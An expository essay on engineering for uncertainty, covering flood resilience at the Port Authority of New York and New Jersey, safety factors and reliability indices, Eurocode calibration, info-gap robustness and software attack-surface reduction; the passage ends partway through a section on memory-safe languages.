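# Designing the System at Risk: Safety Margins, Barriers, Resilience Planning and Response Teams under Uncertainty

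## The decision problem: when the system itself can be changed

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the result depends on something the chooser does not know. In most of its textbook problems, the chooser cannot change the situation, only respond to it, for example by carrying an umbrella or buying a share. Engineers, hospital managers and military planners can often change the system at risk. They cannot forecast the accident, storm or attack that may come, but they can build the system with strength to spare, close off ways in, put several barriers in the path of harm, divide the system into compartments, plan its recovery, or keep a trained team on call. A system that the decision maker can design or alter like this is a configurable system. Deciding what to do with one draws on decision theory, safety engineering and, where the danger comes from an opponent who adapts,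 game theory.

The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs airports, rail lines and other transport works in the region, can change the system it runs. After Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, its staff could not know when the next major storm would come, so they strengthened the system against flooding. By the end of 2013 they had finished a $60 million programme of urgent flood protection, and according to HSToday, a $2.5 billion programme of more than 70 projects followed. They rebuilt the wrecked rail station at Harrison, New Jersey, around a raised plaza, and at Hoboken they installed steel flood doors that one person can close. Before a storm, the authority places staff where it expects to need them, clears drains, tests pumps and opens an emergency operations centre. Its counterpart in Boston also holds yearly drills in which crews put up the flood barriers, according to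 Ledoux's *Massport's Resiliency Initiative*.

The remnants of Hurricane Ida tested the New York work on 1 September 2021, when a record of more than three inches of rain fell on Central Park in an hour. Reid (2021), writing for the American Society of Civil Engineers, reports that the plaza at Harrison stayed dry while the streets around it flooded, and that the water never came near the doors at Hoboken. But water rose inside parts of Newark airport's three terminals and a terminal at LaGuardia, places that Sandy had spared, because the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey had prepared for flooding from the sea and Ida brought rain. The authority's *Climate Resilience Design Guidelines* (2018) put the chance that downpours would become more frequent above 90 per cent and warned that they could overwhelm the drains, but gave explicit design rules only for coastal flooding and left rain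 to a later edition.

Because the authority could change the design, it thus did not have to predict Ida for the plaza at Harrison to work. The plaza kept out rainwater as well as it would have kept out the sea. But the authority still depended on another kind of forecast, because it had to judge which buildings to raise.

### Risk, uncertainty and the event

The economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in 1921. Under risk, the chooser knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in a game of dice, while under uncertainty the probabilities are unknown. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Ignorance in Engineering Systems Design* (Oehmen and Kwakkel, 2022) adds a level called ignorance, where some of the outcomes are unknown too. Designers find it hard to tell uncertainty from ignorance in practice, so it is simpler to let "uncertainty" cover both probabilities that are unknown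 or too imprecise to rely on and outcomes that nobody has foreseen.

Many decision theorists reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. They treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about anything, and on this view every uncertainty becomes a risk. Oehmen and Kwakkel respond by asking what happens if people hold different beliefs, what evidence supports those beliefs, and why surprises happen so often. The dispute matters less to a port engineer than it may seem. Someone can always give a probability for a great flood, but the engineer still needs to know how much the design should depend on it.

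The initiating event is whatever starts the trouble, be it a failure, an accident, a natural event or an attack. The term is common in nuclear safety, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event tree* has the gloss "a challenge to plant operation". The drafters of a nuclear standard, the *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022), which GlobalSpec distributes, insist on keeping it apart from the hazard behind it. A hurricane may cause a reactor to shut down automatically, or lead its operators to shut it down, and either of these is an initiating event. The plant may also run straight through the hurricane, and then there has been a hazard but no initiating event. The arithmetic follows:

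frequency of initiating events = frequency of the hazard × chance that the hazard, once it comes, disturbs the plant

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a severe storm strikes a port once every 20 years on average and disables it half the time, so the port loses service once every 40 years. If the owner strengthens the port so that only one such storm in ten disables it, it loses service once every 200 years, even though the storms are just as frequent and no one has learned anything new about them.

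Robustness is the ability to keep working, unchanged, across a wide range of conditions. Resilience is the ability to lose function for a time, recover it and adapt. Harrison's plaza was robust, while the New York subway had to rely on resilience when it took in as much as 75 million gallons during Ida, shut down temporarily and then reopened. Oehmen and Kwakkel use resilience more broadly, treating robustness as one of several properties it includes. They also take from the ecologist C. S. Holling the idea that resilience means general preparedness for a surprising future, as opposed to specialised defences against listed events. The narrower sense is more useful for budgeting, because strengthening a wall and planning a reopening are separate expenses.

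### Adding redesign to the list of actions

The usual model of a decision consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the decision maker, and the outcomes. *Defining the analytical complexity of decision problems under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2024) treats each action a as a function that turns the unknown state of the world s into an outcome, Gₐ(s). It splits s into Y, the condition of the system under the decision maker's control, and X, everything outside that system. Many practical problems are about limiting the harm that X does to Y.

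When the system is fixed, we can only respond to X, and a good response requires a good guess about X. A small example shows what changes when we can also alter the system. The numbers are invented and give the cost of each action for one approaching storm, with the cost of raising the terminal spread over all the storms of its lifetime.

| Action | No flood | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Stay open | 0 | 100 |
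| Close for the storm | 10 | 10 |
| Raise the terminal in advance | 4 | 6 |

An owner who can only open or close needs a forecast for every storm, because closing saves money only when the chance of a flood exceeds 10 per cent. If the owner can also raise the terminal, closing is never the best choice, because raising costs less in both columns. An owner whose aim is never to lose more than 8 can then choose without probabilities, since only the raised terminal stays within that limit whatever happens. This is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. For an owner who wants the lowest average cost, raising beats staying open if the chance of a flood is above about 4 per cent, and one rough judgement about the site can settle that without a forecast for every storm.

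The example overstates the case for redesign because it leaves out any hazard that a raised floor does not stop and makes the redesign cheap.

*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (Sriver, Lempert and colleagues, 2018) examines whether the Port of Los Angeles should harden a container terminal against extreme sea levels at its next major upgrade, when the work would cost least. The electrical conduits under the terminal lie 2.8 metres above mean sea level, and the largest rise above the normal level in a century of tide records was about 1.5 metres. The study assumes that hardening would cost 1 per cent as much as the upgrade. Nobody could confidently estimate five of the quantities involved, including the speed and timing of any abrupt rise in the sea and the working life of the terminal, so the study assigned them no probabilities and tested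 500 combinations of values spread across the plausible ranges. Hardening failed the cost-benefit test in 327 combinations and passed in 173, in a few cases saving up to 20 times its cost.

The sample was designed to cover the possible futures, not to weight them by likelihood, so the 327 failures do not mean that hardening has a 65 per cent chance of being a waste. The team used the sample to find the futures in which hardening pays. These shared a rapid rise in sea level, to roughly two metres by 2100, a terminal life of more than 50 years, and markedly higher short-term surges. The team calculated that this combination would need a probability of at least 7 per cent to justify the cost, or more if the futures with the largest savings are the less likely ones. The port therefore had to judge only whether the probability was above or below that threshold. Published projections put the sea-level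 condition alone at 14 to 16 per cent, so the other two would each need a probability of about two thirds for the combination to reach 7 per cent. The researchers concluded that the port might reasonably leave this terminal as it was. Extended work on four of the port's facilities found one where hardening might be worthwhile.

The method led to much the same advice as a conventional analysis with a full set of probabilities, but its answer depended less on numbers in which nobody had much confidence. Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019) state in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* that methods of this kind are worth the effort when the uncertainty is deep and the decision maker has many options. With few options, the older practice of predicting first and then acting does nearly as well.

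### Gutfraind's pivotal properties

Gutfraind observes that uncertainty affects nearly every practical decision, yet practitioners routinely find workable answers, often without calculating any probabilities. He attributes this to what he calls pivotal properties, features of many problems that let someone reach an acceptable solution despite the uncertainty.

He compares an investor choosing among firms that have untried technologies with the manager of a small health department preparing for a pandemic. Each has $10 million to allocate over two years, and neither can forecast much. The investor has one objective and can share the risk with others, while the manager has to weigh deaths, illness and economic damage for several groups of people and cannot transfer the danger to anyone. Both can still hire staff, design procedures and prepare contingency plans.

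To find such properties systematically, Gutfraind collected over 90 strategies for coping with uncertainty from research on decision heuristics, articles, monographs, interviews, and his own work in engineering, software, consulting and counter-terrorism. He also hired anonymous online assistants to list problems they had solved in daily life. For each strategy, he asked what must be true of a situation for the strategy to work. He contrasted pairs of problems, looked for what made a given problem easier or harder, and merged similar properties. He kept the 19 properties that at least one strategy logically required and that appeared in at least two fields. They include a reversible decision, a small set of possible events, a hazard that people can detect early or contain, and a known adversary.

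"Configurable system" is one of the nineteen. Gutfraind defines it as a problem in which the available actions include "designing or improving a system under decision makers' control". He lists four remedies that depend on it: multi-layered defence, resilient design, an incident response unit, and development by prototype. He puts automatic containment and reducing the area exposed to harm under "containable hazard", although an owner would also have to be able to alter the system to use them.

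The number of pivotal properties gives a rough score of how hard a problem is to analyse. In the simplest version, each property removes the same fraction c of the remaining difficulty, so a problem with n properties scores (1 − c)ⁿ. With an invented value of one half for c, three properties reduce the score to one eighth. Gutfraind concedes that the formula is somewhat arbitrary and recommends it mainly for comparing related problems. It also measures only the difficulty of finding a solution, not of carrying it out, which is a large omission for a port authority with a $2.5 billion programme.

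Configurability is also in tension with another of the nineteen items on the list, "small action space". A handful of options is easy to compare, but the power to redesign a system makes the options almost endless. Configurability therefore helps someone who will accept a good design, but makes it harder to find the best one.

### Changing the system or speeding the response

In a companion paper, *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, Gutfraind (2023) sorts more than 110 strategies into six categories, two of which matter here. Structural strategies, of which he counts 39, design or modify the system or organisation at risk. Examples include layered barriers and a sacrificial part that breaks so that a more important one survives. Reactive strategies, of which he counts 10, improve the detection of an event or the speed and efficiency of the response without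 fundamentally changing the design of the thing at risk. Examples include early warning systems and incident response units. Structural measures tend to be passive and always present, whereas reactive ones involve fast, intense activity around the time of the event. Gutfraind finds reactive measures mostly in larger and more complex systems, where they supplement structural ones. He also suggests comparing designs by measurable proxies, such as how much radiation a shield absorbs, when nobody can calculate the final effect on safety.

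Gutfraind alone coded these categories, revising them several times after collecting about 60 strategies. No second coder sorted the same material, so there is no measure of how often another expert would agree. He acknowledges that the properties came from qualitative judgement and calls for a documented process with several experts. Some placements look debatable. Contingency planning counts as structural, though a plan takes effect after the event, and automatic containment counts as reactive, though it has to be built into the system beforehand. An incident response unit depends on a configurable system in one paper but leaves the system at risk essentially unaltered in the other. These descriptions are consistent only if the owner's configurable system includes the organisation around the system at risk. The counts cover the strategies he collected and don't measure how well they work.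 The distinction is still useful for separating owners who can rebuild their systems from those who can only prepare.

The six measures are easier to order by when they take effect. Reducing and hardening the attack surface, the set of points at which an attacker can act on a system, comes first because it stops some attempts before they do damage. A safety factor, the ratio of the load a system can bear to the load its designers expect, matters when the load arrives. Defence in depth, several barriers in series, takes effect as one barrier after another gives way. These three measures mainly make harm rarer. Compartmentalisation keeps damage from spreading once something has broken. A response team arrives while the damage is still growing, and resilience planning covers the period from the loss of function to its return. These three make harm smaller. Economists call spending to make harm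 rarer self-protection and spending to make it smaller self-insurance.

Whether a measure makes a harm rarer or smaller depends on what one counts as the harm. At the World Trade Center, the Port Authority has installed a deployable flood wall around the perimeter, protection at each entrance and vent shaft, and, below ground, high-capacity pumps and shielding for critical equipment. The pumps make a flood in the basement smaller and the loss of electrical equipment there rarer.

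## Safety factors and margins

Designers who cannot forecast a load usually start by building in more strength than they expect to need. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sorted 24 principles of safety engineering into four families, one of which consists of such reserves. Designers commonly set the size of the reserve with a safety factor. If they expect a footbridge to carry at most 40 tonnes and use a factor of 2, they size the beams to hold 80 tonnes by calculation.

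A structure can have several safety factors because it can fail in several ways. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, notes that a part may need one factor against permanent deformation and another against fatigue, the slow cracking caused by repeated loading. He also distinguishes safety factors from safety margins, which are differences rather than ratios. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft a minimum distance apart.

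A factor suits errors that grow with the load. An engineer who may misjudge a weight by a fifth needs a bigger reserve on a heavy bridge than on a light one. A margin suits errors that stay about the same size, and it is the only sensible choice when the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The conduits at the Port of Los Angeles terminal, at 2.8 metres, have a margin of roughly 1.3 metres over the record rise of about 1.5 metres. Dividing the two heights gives a factor of about 1.9, but measuring both from the low-tide mark would change that ratio without changing the margin.

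Toxicologists use safety factors too, but as divisors. They take the highest dose that did no observable harm to animals and commonly divide it by 10, because people may be more sensitive than the animals tested, and by another 10, because some people are more sensitive than others. If that dose were 50 milligrams, for example, the limit for people would be 0.5 milligrams. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe further divisors for short trials and gaps in the data. They compare safety factor rules to the three-second rule for following another car, which accounts for reaction times and brakes without requiring the driver to calculate anything.

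Numerical safety factors are fairly recent in engineering. Ancient builders worked by trial and error and rules of proportion. According to *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024), the stone in a Greek temple carried a tenth or a hundredth of the stress that would have crushed it. After the theory of material strength entered ordinary practice in the eighteenth century, engineers could calculate how close a structure was to breaking and needed a rule for how close was acceptable. Hansson traces the term "factor of safety" to W. J. M. Rankine's 1858 manual of applied mechanics, the earliest use in the Oxford English Dictionary. In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension.

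Early safety factors came from judgement, and code writers adjusted them until society accepted the result. In Britain the factor for reinforcing steel was 2.0 in the early twentieth century. In 1939, when steel was short, the British Standards Institution cut it to 1.8 for direct tension and 1.6 for bending. After the war, engineers judged that these lower values had been safe enough and settled on 1.7 for both, as Teichgräber recounts.

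According to the standard accounts that Hansson summarises, a safety factor should compensate for five sources of failure:

- loads higher than the designer foresaw;
- material worse than the designer foresaw;
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails;
- a failure mechanism that nobody knows about;
- human error, for example in the design.

Engineers can often describe loads and materials with statistics. Most of the debate about safety factors concerns how to deal with flawed theory, unknown mechanisms and human error, which are mistakes in the calculation or its foundations.

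### The reliability index

Engineers proposed a statistical basis for the safety factor in the 1940s, and probabilistic design became an established theory in the 1960s, according to The FESI Bulletin (2018). The simplest version assumes that the strength R and the load L vary independently. The structure fails when the reserve, R − L, drops below zero.

The mean of the reserve is the mean strength minus the mean load. Its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is the sum of the two variances. This follows from squaring the deviation of R minus the deviation of L: the squares of the two deviations remain, and the product of the two averages to zero because strength and load are independent. Uncertainty about the load therefore adds to uncertainty about the strength and never cancels it. The reliability index, written β, is the number of standard deviations between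 the mean reserve and zero:

β = (mean strength − mean load) ÷ √(variance of strength + variance of load)

If strength and load both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so does the reserve. The probability of failure is then Φ(−β), the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its centre.

In an invented example, a beam has a mean strength of 150 and a mean load of 100, both with a standard deviation of 15. The reliability index is 50 ÷ √(225 + 225), or 2.36, and the probability of failure is about 0.9 per cent. If the standard deviation of the load doubles to 30, the ratio of mean strength to mean load is still 1.5, but the index falls to 50 ÷ √(225 + 900), or 1.49, and the probability of failure rises to about 6.8 per cent. To restore the index to 2.36, the designer would have to raise the mean strength to about 179, a factor of nearly 1.8.

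The same formula can be written with the safety factor in it. If F is the ratio of mean strength to mean load, and v and w are the standard deviations of strength and load as fractions of their means, then

β = (F − 1) ÷ √(F²v² + w²)

A factor therefore indicates the level of safety only to someone who also knows v and w. Its value also depends on which strength and load one compares. Codes commonly use cautious figures called characteristic values, such as the strength that 95 per cent of specimens exceed and the load that only 5 per cent of loads exceed. In the beam with the steadier load, both are about 125, so the factor is 1.0 on characteristic values, compared with 1.5 on mean values.

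### From a target to a building code

Code writers in the 1960s considered a full probability calculation too complicated for daily practice, so they developed the partial factor method, which gives each kind of load and each material its own safety factor. The designer multiplies every characteristic load by its load factor, divides every characteristic strength by its material factor, and checks that the reduced strength still covers the increased load. Code writers do the probability work beforehand, when they choose the factors.

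Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, sets out a simple way to choose them. The code writers pick a target for β, then calculate a design value, a deliberately unfavourable one, for each quantity:

design value = mean × (1 − α × β × V)

Here V is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and α is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how much the quantity contributes to the total uncertainty. It is positive for strengths and negative for loads, so design strengths lie below the mean and design loads above it. The partial factor is the ratio between the design value and the characteristic value. Suppose, with invented figures, that a load has a V of 15 per cent, an α of −0.7, and a characteristic value equal to its mean. A target reliability index of 3.8 then gives a load factor of 1.40. If V is 30 per cent, the factor rises to 1.80.

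The Eurocodes, the European standards for load-bearing structures, set a target reliability index of 3.8 over a working life of 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000 on the bell curve. The target rises to 4.3 where the consequences of failure would be severe and falls to 3.3 where they would be slight. The usual load factors are 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the structure's own weight, and 1.5 for wind, snow and the people and goods inside. The material factors include 1.5 for concrete in compression and 1.15 for reinforcing steel.

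Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, checked how well these factors meet the target for nine combinations of material and failure mode under many mixtures of load, 810 design equations in all. The 2022 draft of the revised code offers member states three alternative rules for combining loads. The average reliability index, weighted by how common each kind of structure is, was 3.74 under one rule and 3.51 and 3.48 under the others. An index of 3.48 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 4,000, more than three times the target.

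The averages conceal a wide spread. Under the rule that came closest to the target, the index for individual cases ran from 2.4 to 4.5, or from about 1 failure in 120 to 1 in 300,000. The rules with lower averages gave somewhat more even results. Much of the unevenness comes from applying the factor of 1.5 to variable loads that differ greatly in how uncertain they are. The team calculated which factors would bring every case as close as possible to 3.8:

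| Load | Existing factor | Recalibrated factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Wind | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| Snow | 1.5 | 2.35 |
| People and goods | 1.5 | 1.60 |

Recalibrating the factors reduced the standard deviation of the index from 0.46 to 0.24. Buildings that mostly carry their own weight could then use less material, while light roofs in snowy places would need more.

Köhler and colleagues warn against reading the absolute figures literally, because they depend on the assumed distributions. European countries have applied the different rules for about 20 years, and no one has reported more failures as a result. The team trusts the spread between cases more, because it changes less when the assumptions change. The spread is good evidence that the present code provides uneven safety, but weaker evidence that any particular building is unsafe.

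### The dispute over probabilistic design

Some engineers concluded long ago that the probability of failure should replace the safety factor. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, a paper in the library of the American Society of Civil Engineers, treats the ratio of strength to load as a random quantity and denies that any single value of that ratio has engineering significance. The two invented beams above both have a factor of 1.5, yet one is about seven times as likely to fail. Another complaint is that safety factors are arbitrary. A wartime shortage led Britain to abandon its old factor of 2.0 for steel, and nobody had ever calculated how much safety that factor provided.

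The Netherlands has applied probabilistic design to its flood defences on a large scale. When Dutch guidelines for dikes and dunes still used fixed rules, Bakker and Vrijling found in *Probabilistic Design of Sea Defences* that the results depended on engineers' instinct in choosing design conditions. In their illustrative calculations, failure probabilities differed by a factor of 1,000. Since 2017, Dutch standards have instead set a maximum probability of flooding. In *Reliability-based partial factors for flood defenses*, Jongejan, Diermanse and colleagues (2020) derived partial factors from those probabilities for engineers to use in ordinary assessments. *Safety standards of flood defenses*, from an earlier stage of that work, describes factors obtained this way as "far from arbitrary".

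Hansson defends the older practice, arguing that the probabilities are least reliable where designers need them. Failures come from the tails of the distributions, the rare very high loads and very low strengths, where data are scarce. Test results often cannot establish which of two families of curve describes a material. The choice can matter enormously in the tails, though it hardly matters near the middle. Suppose a load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, again with invented numbers. The chance of a load above 130 is 2.3 per cent under a normal curve and 3.3 per cent under a lognormal curve, which has a longer tail of high values. Few data sets would be enough to distinguish the two. The chance of a load above 160 is about 3 in 100,000 under the normal curve and about 6 in 10,000 under the lognormal, roughly 20 times as high.

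Errors in the theory are harder to deal with because, as Hansson observes, it is difficult to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. If an analysis gives a failure probability of one in a million, there may still be a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis is badly mistaken, and in that case the structure might fail one time in ten. The overall probability of failure is then about one in 10,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the possible mistake in the analysis, and the two numbers used to estimate it, one in a thousand and one in ten, are guesses.

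Most decisions resemble an expedition into a jungle that may contain unknown dangers. The literature on risk uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating every decision as if it took place in a casino, where the odds are known.

Defenders of probability can answer part of this. Vrouwenvelder grants that data are too scarce to base probabilities on frequencies alone, so he treats them as degrees of belief. Ignorance about a model then enters the calculation in the same way as scatter in the material, and engineers can update the result when they inspect the structure. This works reasonably well for uncertain loads, materials and models. But he also writes that methods for predicting human error are still far from being meaningfully connected to structural calculations, and that engineers may overlook some hazards altogether. For these he relies on quality control and on a separate requirement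 that local damage, whatever its cause, should not bring down the whole structure. He and Hansson therefore differ little on human error and unknown mechanisms.

Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that the two approaches complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is useful for setting priorities and judging what a safety measure achieves, but in most applications it cannot give an objective probability of failure. They regard safety factors as indispensable against dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

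Safety factors do seem to protect against unknown failure mechanisms, but that does not tell anyone how large a factor should be. A factor of 2 protects against an unknown mechanism only if the mechanism weakens the structure by less than half, which no one can check beforehand. Calibration can also remove protection unintentionally. Teichgräber studies "hidden safety", the reserve that exists because a standard model of wind or traffic is conservative. An engineer who replaces that model with a more accurate one and keeps the same factors may lose a reserve that no one had accounted for.

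### Info-gap robustness

Information-gap (info-gap) theory offers a way to interpret a safety factor without probabilities. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed it from work on mechanical reliability. According to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, its basic question is how wrong the data and models can be before a design stops giving an adequate result. The answer is a number that Ben-Haim calls the robustness of the design.

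In the simplest case the designer knows the strength R and has an estimate of the load. The true load may exceed the estimate by some fraction h, and the designer does not know how large h could be. The structure survives as long as

estimated load × (1 + h) ≤ R

The largest h that satisfies this is R ÷ estimated load − 1, or the safety factor minus one. A design with a factor of 1.5 therefore tolerates a load 50 per cent above the estimate, and one with a factor of 1 tolerates no error.

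Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, examines a cantilever, a beam fixed at one end, under a load spread along its length. The lightest beam that keeps the stress within a given limit tapers evenly to nothing at its free end. If the true load exceeds the estimate by any amount, the stress goes over the limit, so this optimal design has zero robustness to error in the load estimate. Ben-Haim generalises this result into a theorem about the conflict between performance and robustness. He recommends that designers accept good enough performance and then make the design as robust as they can.

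In *Safety Factors and Info-Gap Robustness*, Ben-Haim (2022) chooses the load error that the cantilever should tolerate, as a fraction of the estimated load, and calculates how much thickness to add along the whole beam. Bending stress is inversely proportional to the square of the thickness, so a beam that tolerates a 50 per cent error must be 22 per cent thicker at the fixed end (√1.5 times as thick). Adding the same amount everywhere increases the material by 45 per cent, and most of the excess is near the free end, where the beam does not need it. Thickening each part in proportion gives the same tolerance with 22 per cent more material.

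The theory's most persistent critic is the operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich. Sniedovich (2022) dates his objections to a 2006 report and says that Ben-Haim attended two of his lectures on them in 2007. In a *guided tour* of the theory, he writes that it is said to provide robustness against severe uncertainty in general but provides it only near a poor estimate. The calculation starts at the estimate, moves outwards and stops at the first failure, so outcomes further out do not affect the result.

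In an invented example, a machine will vibrate at an unknown frequency between 0 and 1,000 cycles a minute, and the best estimate, a wild guess, is 100. Mounting A works only up to 160. Mounting B fails only between 130 and 140, where it resonates. Info-gap analysis gives A a robustness of 60 and B 30, so it ranks A higher, although B works across 99 per cent of the range.

Ben-Haim replies that the analysis has no boundary. He places no upper limit on the horizon of uncertainty, so the sets of possible loads grow without end and contain no worst case. In a 2010 passage reproduced in Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), he adds that there may be a worst case, but that we cannot know it and should not base policy on guesses about it. A designer can choose between policies without stating how wrong the model is. Ben-Haim (2012) also argues that a robust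 choice is sometimes a good probabilistic bet.

Allowing unbounded sets answers those who want the designer to name a worst case, but it does not rescue mounting B, because robustness still depends only on how far the nearest failure lies from the estimate. The objection has less force against the ordinary safety factor. When extra load can only do harm, a beam that bears 160 survives every load that a beam that bears 150 survives, so it is at least as likely to survive under any distribution of loads. The ranking of the two beams therefore does not depend on the quality of the estimate. The size of the factor does, because knowing that a beam tolerates a 50 per cent error is useful only to a designer who has some idea whether such errors are common.

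### Where margins fail

Extra strength takes more money and material. Buildings in the European Union use 1.2 to 1.4 billion tonnes of material a year, about three tonnes per inhabitant, according to figures Teichgräber cites. Köhler and colleagues see the uneven safety of current codes as a major obstacle to using less. In a bridge, tower or aircraft, the extra material also adds to the load, so each further increase in strength raises the safety factor by less.

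Vrouwenvelder gives the elementary rule for deciding how much safety to build in, which is to minimise the cost of building plus the probability of failure times the cost of failure. The Eurocode reliability targets do not follow this rule closely, because they vary with the consequences of failure but not with the cost of extra safety. Two structures with the same consequences of failure have the same target, even if one can be strengthened at almost no cost and the other is expensive to strengthen.

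Rising loads reduce a safety margin even when the structure does not deteriorate. Suppose the hypothetical beam has a mean strength of 150 and the steadier load, with a mean of 100 that rises by 1 per cent a year. After 20 years the mean load is 122, and the chance that the load exceeds the strength has risen from 0.9 per cent to about 9 per cent. After 41 years the mean load equals the mean strength.

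Nuclear plants face this problem with floods, storms and heat. US regulators use risk measures that assume hazards occur at a constant frequency, usually taken from historical records. Faraji Najarkolaie, Irish and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Developing a Risk-Informed Decision-Making Framework*, warn that this can understate long-term risk, and that parts which look unimportant today may become critical later. Updating the calculation is difficult because official descriptions of emissions scenarios usually give no numerical probabilities. One alternative they discuss is adaptive design, in which the owner builds in the capacity to alter or upgrade the protection, monitors the hazard, and acts when set criteria are met. This replaces part of the margin with an option to add more later. However, it takes effort at the design stage and may do little for existing plants.

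A margin protects only against the kind of load the designer calculated it for. Taller flood doors at Hoboken would not have kept Ida's rain out of the terminals at Newark. Different hazards need different measures, and several independent barriers may stop a hazard that gets past a single strong one.

Vrouwenvelder leaves deliberate attacks out of his reliability calculations because the attacker generally aims to produce a load greater than the strength. If a designer doubles the strength of a door, the attacker may bring a heavier tool or try a window, and statistics of past loads give little guidance about either response.

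## Reducing and hardening the attack surface

Safety factors protect against loads that fall on a structure regardless of where it is weak. Suppose nine sections of a fence can each withstand a force of 200 and a tenth can withstand only 50. A tree that falls on a random section with a force of 100 breaks the fence one time in ten. A burglar who can apply the same force finds the weak section first and gets in every time, even though the fence's average strength is 185, nearly twice that force.

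The owner's risk from random loads is an average over all the points where a load could land, but an opponent who can inspect the system can choose the worst point. The risk from such an opponent is therefore the risk at that point, and strengthening any other point does not reduce it.

The risk of deliberate attack is also hard to quantify. In the 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set safety goals for nuclear plants but left out sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material, for which it saw "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk", as Smith, Youngblood and colleagues (2021) recount in *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors*. The Commission relied on fixed security requirements instead. Gutfraind gives adaptive adversaries their own category of 11 strategies, including misleading the opponent and adapting quickly.

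An owner who can redesign the system can also leave attackers fewer points to act on and make the remaining points harder to use.

### Measuring the attack surface

Security engineers used the term "attack surface" loosely until researchers tried to measure attack surfaces. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed counting a system's opportunities for attack instead of the bugs in its code. They described these opportunities along three dimensions: the attacker's targets and the things that help reach them, the channels and protocols used to reach them, and the access rights that govern their use. The count is relative, so it can show that one version of a system is more exposed than another but not how safe either is.

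Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing developed this into a more general measure in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). They begin with the parts of a program that exchange data with the outside world. Entry points take data in, and exit points send it out. Channels, such as network connections, let an outsider reach the program, and some stored data, such as a shared file, can carry an attacker's input to it later. Each of these resources then receives a weight:

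weight = damage potential ÷ attacker's effort

Damage potential is how much harm an attacker could do through the resource. Manadhata and Wing estimate it mainly from the privileges the resource runs with, and they estimate effort from the access rights an attacker would need to use the resource. Adding up the weights gives separate totals for entry and exit points, channels, and data.

Suppose a file server has two entry points, each weighted by its damage potential divided by the effort needed to use it, with invented numbers for both. The first has full control of the machine and requires no login, so its damage potential is 5, its effort is 1 and its weight is 5. The second runs with an ordinary user's rights and requires a login, so its damage potential is 3, its effort is 3 and its weight is 1. The total is 6. Requiring a login for the first entry point reduces the total to 2.7, while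 giving it ordinary rights instead reduces the total to 4. Doing both reduces it to 2, and removing the entry point reduces it to 1.

Manadhata and Wing tested the measure on two open-source file-transfer servers and two email servers, and applied it to business software with the company SAP. Neither email server had the smaller surface on all three totals, so an owner choosing between them would have to decide which total mattered most. To check the factors in the measure, they surveyed system administrators and analysed Microsoft's security bulletins. These results are reasonable evidence that privileges and access rights matter to attackers, but much weaker evidence for any particular number, because someone still has to choose the values, such as 5 for full control and 3 for ordinary rights.

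The measure does not account for code quality. A careless program and a careful one with the same entry points and privileges get the same score, and Manadhata and Wing warn that a large surface does not imply many flaws. The totals also add up the weights of entry points, although an attacker may need only one way in. A hundred entry points weighted 0.05 each give the same total as one weighted 5, but an owner would probably worry more about the single one. Because the measure covers software, it omits employees whom an attacker might deceive and suppliers whose products the owner trusts.

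### Removing functions and privileges

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the reasoning behind a small attack surface in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), well before the term was common. Universities still teach the paper's eight design principles. Levchenko (2017) used the original pages in *CSE 127*, a computer security course.

One principle, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. This is good advice for any system, but Saltzer and Schroeder give a reason specific to security. Normal use does not reveal an unwanted way into a system, because ordinary users do not try improper routes. Someone has to find it by inspecting the system line by line, which is practical only if the system is small.

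Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend fail-safe defaults, which means refusing access unless a rule permits it. If a designer forgets to permit something, a legitimate user soon complains, whereas forgetting to forbid something lets the system allow what it should not, and possibly nobody notices. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which nobody can use to come in and which people inside may use only in an emergency.

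Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Network segmentation applies the same idea to groups of machines. Because least privilege limits damage, it is mainly self-insurance, whereas removing an entry point is self-protection.

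In *Less is More* (2019), Amin Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis recorded which code ran while they exercised the features of four popular web applications, then deleted the rest. The applications could still do the recorded tasks with 46 per cent less code and half the complexity. The deleted code included parts linked to tens of known vulnerabilities. However, the method preserves only what the recording covers, so it may delete a feature that somebody uses once a year. An owner therefore has to know what the users need, which in a large organisation is often harder than deleting the code.

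### Memory-safe languages and verified components

An owner who cannot remove an entry point can rewrite the code behind it with fewer flaws. Many serious software flaws are memory safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not. The older languages C and C++ leave programmers mostly responsible for preventing these errors. Memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust prevent most of them automatically.

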